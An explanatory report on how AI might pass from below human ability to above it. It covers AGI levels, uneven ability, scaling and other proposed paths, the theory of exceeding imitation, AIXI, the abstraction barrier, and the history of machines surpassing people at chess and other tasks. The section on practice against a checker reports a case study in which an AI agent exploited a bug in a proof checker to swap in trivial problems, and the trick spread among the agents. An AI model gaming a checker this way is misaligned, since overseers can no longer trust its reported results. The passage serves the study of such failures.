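# How AI could pass from below human ability to above it: the proposed paths and the evidence for them

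## What the levels mean and which paths have been proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system about as able as the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far above human ability in virtually every cognitive domain. Today's AI systems fit neither description neatly, since they outdo people at some tasks and fall short at others. Many of the largest AI organisations have made AGI a target for the next decade, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have predicted superintelligence in the coming years. As early as 1965, the statistician Irving John Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine would redesign itself, and that each version would be better at redesigning itself than the one before, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

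Researchers disagree about whether any known path leads from present systems to general ability above the human level, and whether steady engineering of present methods is enough to follow it. They disagree partly about what the terms mean.

### Above which people, at what, and how fast

"Above human ability" means little until someone has settled which people serve as the comparison, which tasks count, and whether cost and speed matter.

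The threshold depends heavily on which people AI is compared with. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), using Müller and Bostrom's wording, describes as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Scientific American sets the threshold for superintelligence above the best humans, while other authors set it above whole organisations of experts.

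The choice of tasks matters as much. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead scores systems on human cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. A system with no lasting memory would lose many points on the second definition but might still do a lot of paid work.

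Most definitions leave out cost and speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is an exception, noting that a machine may outperform people in generality, quality or speed, and giving the hypothetical example of AGIs that run at 100 times human speed. Cost and speed matter because a system that matches an expert but costs a thousand times her fee would not replace her in practice, while a system that does slightly worse work in a minute may already have taken over the job.

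### The levels of AGI

Later authors often return to the scale in Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades a system by performance (how well it does) and generality (narrow or general). The thresholds below follow the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, and the examples come from the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

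| Level | Threshold | Examples among narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
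| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | |

The scheme rated the chatbots of about 2024 as "Emerging" general systems and placed no general system at a higher level. It rates autonomy, meaning how independently people let a system work, on a separate axis that does not affect the level.

The scheme has known gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it instead of two. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification. Placing a system at the 90th percentile also requires knowing how a good sample of people does on the same test, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that existing efforts lack robust comparisons of this kind.

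*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June and revised in November, borrows the "Competent" level for its definition of AGI, which is median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The match is loose because "Competent" refers to the median skilled adult, who may be able to do things the median person can't, such as translate Japanese. The report sets a much higher bar for superintelligence than Morris and colleagues did. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, not just every individual, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That amounts to at least 100,000 person-years of expert work within about a year.

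The definition also limits the imaginary experts to the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a fixed date, the bar would move as better tools made people more capable, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also accept that a system that only matches experts, but does so across a broad range of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between their two definitions. People can therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

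### Uneven ability

Measured AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern usually called "jaggedness". Both definitions, however, treat ability as a single level.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks compared with people. For each task, they calculate a z-score by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. They cap z-scores at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result doesn't outweigh the rest. The model's "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of its z-scores across tasks. An index of zero means the model is equally strong or weak relative to people on every task.

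The worked example uses two Google models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME, where humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, in about the top 3% of a group of strong competitors. It solved 41% of the puzzles against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average, in about the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both tests, by 2.29 standard deviations on the AIME and 0.47 on the puzzles, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

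Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the numbers are meant only to illustrate the method, but they show why a single crossing date is ill-defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over the two tasks was above the human mean, at +0.49, but its score on the weaker task was well below, and the next model was the first to exceed the human mean on both. With hundreds of tasks there are hundreds of crossings, and the date depends on whether one takes the average, the minimum or some share of tasks. Morris and colleagues favour something close to the minimum, in which a system's weakest abilities set its AGI level. By that definition, the first AGI will already be far better than people at many things when it qualifies, as Genewein and colleagues also expect.

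It is unclear whether AI systems' weakest abilities will catch up with their strongest. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, both now old models, and described highly uneven abilities behind those totals. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared several newer systems and found that they differed more in overall ability than in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities in nearly all of them, while planning actions and tracking hidden objects were among the weakest. A theoretical model in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives one reason to expect this unevenness to last. It treats a model's knowledge as scattered points on a rough landscape and scaling as adding more points, which raises average quality but still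 leaves gaps. Morris and colleagues also lean toward expecting unevenness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

### How developers make and run a current model

A current AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. In pretraining, the network predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly written by people. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Openly documented collections alone contain up to three trillion of these pieces.

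Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but doesn't necessarily do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning works most directly on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that comes with tests or a proof that software can verify, because no person has to judge each attempt. The later stages used to be a small addition to pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have begun to match and overtake it as the largest use of computing power.

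After training, the developers freeze the parameters. A user's conversation can give the model new information, but it doesn't change the parameters. The amount of computation spent on each question, known as test-time compute, can still vary. For example, the model may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, or produce many candidate answers and select one. A model that is also given tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and allowed to work through many steps towards a goal is called an agent.

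According to Genewein and colleagues, there is "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe, as it stands, will not reach AGI. The missing parts they list include learning that continues after training, much longer working memory, and sound decision-making in changing situations. Extra test-time compute does not make up for them, because its benefits level off fairly soon in today's models.

### Four paths

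Genewein and colleagues describe four paths from AGI to superintelligence.

Scaling means larger models, more data and more computing power. It is the only path with a long enough history to fit a forecast, and by one estimate effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) has been growing roughly tenfold a year. Supporters cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise. But computing power alone has rarely been enough. Even in chess, searching every possible line of play is infeasible, and strong programs win because they search selectively. High-quality human text may also run out later this decade. The main unknown is how much ability each further increase in scale would add.

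A new method would replace the core of the present one. Candidates include chips that imitate neurons, reinforcement learning from the start in place of text prediction, and explicit internal models of the world. Such a change might greatly reduce the need for data or energy. Nobody can predict when it will happen, and Genewein and colleagues expect a serious search for a new method mainly if the present one stops improving.

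Many AI systems working together could exceed human ability even if no single system did. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and AI collectives would have advantages that institutes lack, because an operator can copy a trained system in full, including its memories, and the copies can exchange information very quickly. Human groups, however, gain from differences between members as well as from parallel work. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel, but whether they can also provide useful differences is an open research question. Coordination also becomes harder as a group grows.

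Recursive self-improvement, a modern form of Good's idea, is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvement through better code and chip designs, better training data produced by models, and specialisation within groups of agents. Weak versions that still involve people already exist. The loop might accelerate sharply or fade out early, and there is no historical precedent to judge by.

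The four paths are compatible, and progress on one may help the others. None of them requires AGI first. Developers are already scaling models, running groups of agents and using AI to write research code, so the same paths also apply to the earlier progress from today's systems to AGI.

Older lists of proposed paths were longer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered brain emulation, which would copy a particular human brain into software, and ways to enhance human intelligence biologically. Both depend mostly on progress in neuroscience and biology, so evidence about AI models is of little use in judging them. Robotics is also a separate matter, because the disputed question is about AI and cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that in the Levels of AGI scheme, physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it.

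### What it would mean for incremental engineering to be enough

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the present method from "paradigm shifts", and the same distinction can define the claim that incremental engineering is enough. Under this claim, a large pretrained network, extended with further training stages, memory, tools and test-time compute, will reach AGI and then surpass it while remaining the core of the system.

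The claim depends on what counts as "incremental". Genewein and colleagues count learning after deployment as an evolution of current methods, and most current work on it does build on existing models. But if it required giving up training on a large, fixed, pre-collected dataset, calling the result incremental would make the word meaningless. The problems they list that might force such a change include invented facts, hidden instructions in a text that hijack a model, poor reasoning about uncertainty, and a possible inability to form concepts that no human has already formed.

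Rising benchmark scores do little to settle whether the present method is enough, because they are also expected by sceptics who think models are mastering what people already know and can check. Stronger evidence that it is enough would be steady improvement in the weakest abilities under the same basic method, skill that spreads from checkable tasks to tasks without a checker, or a useful new concept absent from the training data. Evidence against it would be a weakness that persists through several generations of models while computing power grows and many engineers work on it. Genewein and colleagues report that all the problems on the list have so far eased somewhat with newer models, but they do not claim to know whether that will continue.

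The answer may also differ between reaching human ability and surpassing it. If individual models level off near human ability, incremental work could still lead to superintelligence, provided that millions of them working together can do what a whole research field does. The outcome would then depend on how much computing power is available and which kinds of problem divide well among many workers.

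Higher levels are harder to observe. No existing benchmark measures general ability beyond that of experts, and no one will hire tens of thousands of specialists for a decade to provide a comparison. Genewein and colleagues concede that their own bar would be completely impractical as a test, and that people who gave a superintelligence only everyday tasks would not recognise it as one.

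## Theory: whether a system trained on human work can exceed it

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, and people make mistakes. When a beginner's most likely next move in chess is a blunder, the best prediction is the blunder. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce human work with its errors, which suggests that a model trained to imitate people cannot exceed their ability.

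*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this argument under simplified conditions. One of several experts, chosen at random, answers each question, and a model learns to predict the answers. With unlimited data, the model reproduces the experts' average behaviour, so if half of them would give a certain answer, the model gives it half the time. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

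Real text breaks one of these conditions, because people write mostly about what they know. Tax lawyers write a large share of the pages on tax law, and ornithologists a large share of those on bird migration. A model that imitated both well would cover more subjects than either, though breadth alone wouldn't make it better at tax law than the best tax lawyer. Zhang and colleagues say a model might outperform every expert through such breadth, but they leave the analysis to later work.

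A system trained on human work can exceed the level of that work in three known ways: by averaging out individual errors, by practising against a reliable checker, and by training on the results of a search.

### Averaging out individual errors

A model outputs a probability for each option, and its operator can adjust how it chooses among them with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it learned in training. At a lower temperature, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This favours the likelier options, and near temperature 0 the model almost always picks the likeliest one.

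Suppose that chess players in a certain position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that samples moves at the same rates also finds the best move 40% of the time. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each bad one, so the best move's share rises to 0.16 out of 0.22, or about 73%. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%, although no player in the data was nearly that reliable.

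Zhang and colleagues show that lowering the temperature works like a majority vote. The players' errors scatter over many moves while their good choices pile up on one, so the vote removes the errors. When the players share an error, the vote makes things worse. Suppose that half of them fall for the same tempting bad move and only 30% find the best one:

| What the players choose | Best move at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
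|---|---|---|---|
| Best move 40%, six bad moves 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Best move 30%, one tempting bad move 50%, two others 10% each | 30% | 25% | 0% |

The vote can also combine the knowledge of specialists. For example, five experts might each be perfect in one field and guess at random among ten answers in the other four. The expert who knows a question's field contributes 20 percentage points to the right answer, and the other four contribute 8 points between them, for a total of 28%. Each wrong answer gets 8%. A model that always picks the most likely answer is therefore right every time, while each expert, tested equally on all five fields, is right 28% of the time.

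To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, on human chess games drawn from a collection of about a billion on the site Lichess. The training data recorded each game only as a string of characters giving the moves and the result. It did not include the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

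At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, higher than any player they learned from. At temperature 1 they did not exceed those players, as the theory predicts. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a weak player might make a losing mistake. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

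The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. If so, stronger players' remaining errors come from things that most of them miss. In support, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. This measurement mainly covers openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data.

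The result refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat its teachers, but it gives little reason to expect superintelligence from imitation. A rating of 1500 is modest, and the method stopped working there. Majority voting is also a poor way to make discoveries, because almost nobody gives a new answer at first, and lowering the temperature makes rare answers rarer. Zhang and colleagues caution that their method removed errors and that they found no evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

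### Practice against a checker, and search

Reinforcement learning avoids the ceiling by changing what the model is rewarded for. A model that writes a program is rewarded if the program passes its tests, whether or not any person would have written it that way. The proof about averages no longer applies, because the model is no longer trained to match people.

The method relies on checking being easier than solving. A model that solves a kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, on average, has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries. When the checker finds a success, training makes similar attempts more likely in the next hundred tries. But if the model never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, so human data still matters as a starting point because it makes the first successes more likely.

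The checker must also be correct. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Training on those rewards would have taught the agents to exploit the bug. The danger grows above the human level, because people can no longer compare an answer with a better one of their own. Genewein and colleagues regard designing feedback for general ability in that range as an unsolved problem.

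A system can also improve through search. A chess program's network can suggest promising moves without looking ahead, but the program chooses better if it also works through the possible replies. Developers can then train the network to predict the move the search chose. This improves the network's suggestions, so the next search starts from better ones, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play this way.

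The same cycle could work for language models, with extra test-time compute replacing the game search. The model spends a long time on a question, and its developers train the next version to produce the improved answer directly. Genewein and colleagues consider this a possible way around the shortage of human text, especially when millions of users supply questions. But repeatedly training a model on its own unselected output can make its performance level off or degrade.

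A search needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones. In chess, the rules determine who won, and in programming, tests can do much of the judging. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms. No comparable evaluator exists for a legal strategy or a theory of history, and a model that judges its own answers may reinforce its mistakes. So in theory a system that starts from human work can exceed it, but the route is clear only where there is a reliable way to judge the results.

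### Universal intelligence and AIXI

More abstract theory concerns how capable any system could be, regardless of how people build it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote Genewein and colleagues' report, proposed a universal measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its average performance over all computable tasks, meaning every combination of an environment and a reward that a computer program could in principle simulate.

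Simpler tasks count for more in the average. A task's weight halves with each additional bit in the shortest program that describes it, so a task that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. If a light flashes red, green, red, green, the hypothesis that the colours alternate gets a high weight because its description is short. The hypothesis that they alternate until the thousandth flash and then stay red also fits, but gets less weight because its description is longer. AIXI updates these weights with each observation, then chooses the actions with the highest expected long-term reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it runs an experiment whenever it expects the information to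 gain more reward than the experiment gives up.

On this theory's scale of general ability, AIXI is at the top, people would fall somewhere below it, and other systems could fall in between. The theory also describes algorithms that approach AIXI as they receive more computing power. The mathematics of learning and decision-making gives no reason for a ceiling near the human level, so any such ceiling must come from physics, economics or particular methods.

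But nobody can build AIXI. It would have to account for the output of every possible program, including programs that never finish, and no general procedure can identify those. With straightforward approximations, each equal step in intelligence requires rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't enough by itself for an engineer to build a modern engine. The measure may also reward the wrong things, because doing well on average across all computable worlds is different from being useful in this one.

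Some theorists view the pretraining of a large network on varied data as a limited approximation to ideal prediction, which makes up most of AIXI's work. Adding planning would give something roughly like AIXI. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to the idea that the present method could go far, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The behavior of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power is very weak evidence of how much a real network learns from a finite collection of text.

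### The abstraction barrier

The opposing view is that models trained on human work inherit human concepts and can't form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and attribute it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. The underlying argument comes from *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), a paper about consciousness. Lerchner argues that computation is a description someone applies to a physical process. A voltage in a chip, for example, counts as a 1 only because an engineer decided to read it that way. He argues that dividing the continuous physical world into meaningful symbols requires a being that has experiences, and that a computer only manipulates symbols such beings have already made.

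In the version about ability, computation alone also can't discover basic new concepts. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which developers train a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The text would contain nothing about calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They find it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

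*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It distinguishes inventing an explanation for a single surprising fact from deriving consequences from known rules and from finding patterns in many examples. It argues that inventing the explanation is the difficult part. On its account, Einstein used thought experiments grounded in bodily sensation to arrive at principles that nobody had yet written down.

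Lerchner's step from consciousness to ability is weak, because a machine might discover a useful concept without feeling anything. A new quantity that makes a program's predictions of an experiment more accurate is useful whether or not the program experiences anything. Lerchner's premise about consciousness is also disputed. *Computation Enables Action*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls it absurd to think machine consciousness is impossible and says there is nothing magical about biological brains.

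The thought experiment also sets a test that any individual person would fail, since no one in 1600 could have derived general relativity either. Many people took centuries to develop the concepts, and they had telescopes, laboratories and one another's criticism. A fair comparison would give the machine similar opportunities. Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning through interaction with the world might overcome the barrier, and that large groups of AI systems might compensate for it.

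Recent successes in mathematics don't settle the dispute. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in 2026, many with proofs that software can check, but a proof can be new and very difficult while using only concepts mathematicians already had. The writer Ian Leslie complains that debates of this kind tend to become arguments over definitions, and that it's impossible to refute the standard reply that AI will get there eventually. Researchers can at least test part of the question by training a model on old text.

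### Models trained on historical text

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget the last century doesn't work reliably because later knowledge still affects its answers. Researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old documents instead.

One of the largest such models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They cite a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: whether a model with knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a much fairer test than the pre-Newtonian one, since physicists in 1911 already had special relativity and most of the necessary mathematics.

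Levine and colleagues tested an easier task, writing programs in Python, a modern programming language. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. These models did far worse than counterparts trained on web text, which includes code, though their scores rose slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That suggests some grasp of an inverse operation, but much less than inventing a concept would require.

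A smaller project came closer to Hassabis's question. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and learned mainly from text written before 1900. Its developer then trained it with reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model had to reason about why the old theory failed. One version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version did better. But the person who selected the puzzles knew which observations had turned out to matter, so the model didn't have to pick out a decisive anomaly from thousands of unexplained results, which is a large part of a scientist's work.

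Leakage of later text into the training data makes any success harder to interpret. The standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900, according to the model card for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, although its developers tried to filter out later material.

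One rough check for leaked later text is to measure how much worse a model predicts text from after its cutoff than from before it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that talkie needs 41% more bits per byte for the later text. The figure is 30% for TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, and 42% for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff. The historical models evidently lack much of the knowledge from after their cutoffs, but an average over all text can't rule out a few leaked pages on relativity in their training data.

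Failures are hard to interpret too, because a model of talkie's size wouldn't be expected to invent a major physical theory even if it were trained on modern text. Old documents also make poor training material, because software must first convert scanned pages to text. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

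Larger models would make a better test, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. There is far less text from before Newton, so nobody can run the original thought experiment as stated. The experiments so far neither confirm nor refute the abstraction barrier.

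### Physical and logical limits

Even a system that forms new concepts freely would face limits. No signal travels faster than light, so a computer spread over a large distance must wait for its parts to communicate. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Genewein and colleagues also list limits on measurement. A system can't predict the weather far ahead if tiny errors in its observations grow until they make the forecast useless.

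Time may be a tighter constraint in practice. Thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster, and a trial to test whether a drug prevents disease over ten years takes ten years unless a simulation or an early biological sign can replace it. An AI system might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to wait for the results. If progress depends on new concepts that only experiments can confirm, the pace of experiments would also limit recursive self-improvement.

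Logic and mathematics also set limits. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, and any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Other problems, such as playing perfect chess, have solutions that would take too long to find.

These limits apply to people as well, and none of them is at the human level. They also reveal little about which practical goals a superintelligence could reach, because a good approximation is often enough. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any person without playing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues point out that for many hard problems, the only way to know how good an approximation is possible, or how much computation it would take, may be to find one and run it. We can therefore use theory to rule out provably perfect chess, but not to determine whether a superintelligence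 could cure ageing.

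## History: how machines passed people in games and image recognition

There is no theoretical reason for progress to stop at the human level, but theory doesn't settle how long machines take to get from a beginner's ability to that of the best people. Machines have already done this on a handful of tasks, so researchers can measure how long it took and study what made it possible.

### How long the crossings took

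AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, has tried to date when machines passed people at six tasks. For most of the tasks, its researchers looked for the first program that could attempt the task, the first to match a human beginner and the first to match the best people, and counted the years between these milestones.

| Task | Years below the human range | Years within it | Years above it, up to 2020 |
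|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 (1957–2006) | 14 |
| Go | at most 19 | over 30 (before 1987 to 2017) | 3 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 4, at most 10 | about 38 (1956–1994) | 13, ending with perfect play in 2007 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 20 (1998–2018), to high professional level | 2 |
| ImageNet image classification | over 14 | 3 (2012–2015), from untrained to trained human level | 5 |
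| Detecting diabetic eye disease | not measured | 10 or 20, from just below expert level | not measured |

Many of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957 because a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, shows a machine at beginner level in that year. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, when Go programs had no ratings because they didn't play in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes most of its data from Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there. The end date for draughts is also debatable, since the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before he withdrew because he had cancer.

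The StarCraft figure combines two different games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates beginner-level play to the original game of 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The professional-level result comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018. Many observers objected that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers this objection mostly correct. DeepMind later limited the program to 22 actions per five seconds and made it move the camera around the map as people do. That version outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, so it was among the best players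 but not necessarily better than all of them.

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, shows how much the date when machines pass people can depend on the measure. A screening program needs high sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it flags) and high specificity (the share of healthy eyes it clears). Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, found that individual eye doctors averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity when graded against the pooled opinion of several experts. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4% sensitivity, already better than the doctors, and 83.5% specificity. Google's 2016 program had 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, still slightly below the doctors on specificity. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, although the dates she gives are twenty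 years apart.

Results in clinics have been less impressive. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

How long the crossing took also depends on the thresholds chosen. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up a question from AI Impacts, defines beginner level on ImageNet as about twice the human error rate and superhuman level as half of it. By those definitions, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017. It estimates that the crossing in Limit Hold 'Em poker took 18 years, from better-than-average play in 1997 to unbeatable play in 2015.

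### Chess: decades of work on one method

As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a chess program looks ahead through its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, to a chosen depth. It then scores the resulting positions. A pawn is worth 100 points, a knight or bishop a little over 300, and the program adds or subtracts points for features such as an exposed king. It works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that it will pick the highest-scoring option on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest on theirs.

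The number of positions grows extremely fast as a program looks further ahead. If each player always has 35 legal moves, a program that looks ten half-moves ahead (five by each side) would have to examine about 2.8 million billion positions. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 3. It then tries a second move and finds that the opponent's first reply holds the score to 2. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only lower that move's score further.

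At best, this kind of pruning cuts the effective number of choices per half-move from 35 to about 6, which reduces the example to about 60 million positions. Later programs got the effective number of choices below 2 by searching unpromising moves less deeply. That would leave about a thousand positions, at the risk of missing a good move.

Faster hardware allowed deeper searches. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested how much this helped by playing versions of Belle that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra half-move of depth added about 200 points on the Elo rating scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them on average. A follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. *Computer Chess and Search* nevertheless describes Belle's victory in a world championship playoff as perhaps the best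 evidence of its time that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. If each extra half-move multiplies the work by six, a machine that fast can search almost four half-moves deeper. Experts disagreed about whether deeper search would be enough. Around 1990, according to Regan, Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship level "in any foreseeable time". Hsu's group projected that their machine, Deep Thought, could reach a rating of 3400 with a deep enough search.

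Deep Thought was the first machine to beat a grandmaster under tournament conditions, but in 1989 it lost both its games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its successor, Deep Blue, lost a six-game match to him in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3½ to 2½. By then it had 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers had also built much more chess knowledge into how the chips scored positions, including king safety and the ability to create threats, so the victory doesn't show that speed alone would have been enough. Regan places the outcome between the two projections.

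Chess is the clearest case of machines passing people through steady engineering. Claude Shannon had described the basic approach of searching through moves and scoring positions by 1950, and the programs that passed people still used it. Programs improved through better pruning, faster chips and more careful scoring. Developers later used large-scale automatic testing to set the scoring weights.

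Progress did not noticeably slow near the human level. *Historic trends in chess AI*, another AI Impacts page, finds that the ratings of the best programs on a Swedish list rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress and came partly from new hardware. The same page dates superhuman chess to Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The page on crossing times uses 2006 instead, because a short match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's 2851. The later date is consistent with match results, since the leading human players still drew several matches against computers in 2002 and 2003.

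The best program's rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. Within the human range, it had risen by an average of about 43 points a year, though this figure depends on a poorly sourced starting rating of 800. With a 656-point lead, the 2020 program should score about 98% against the 2006 one.

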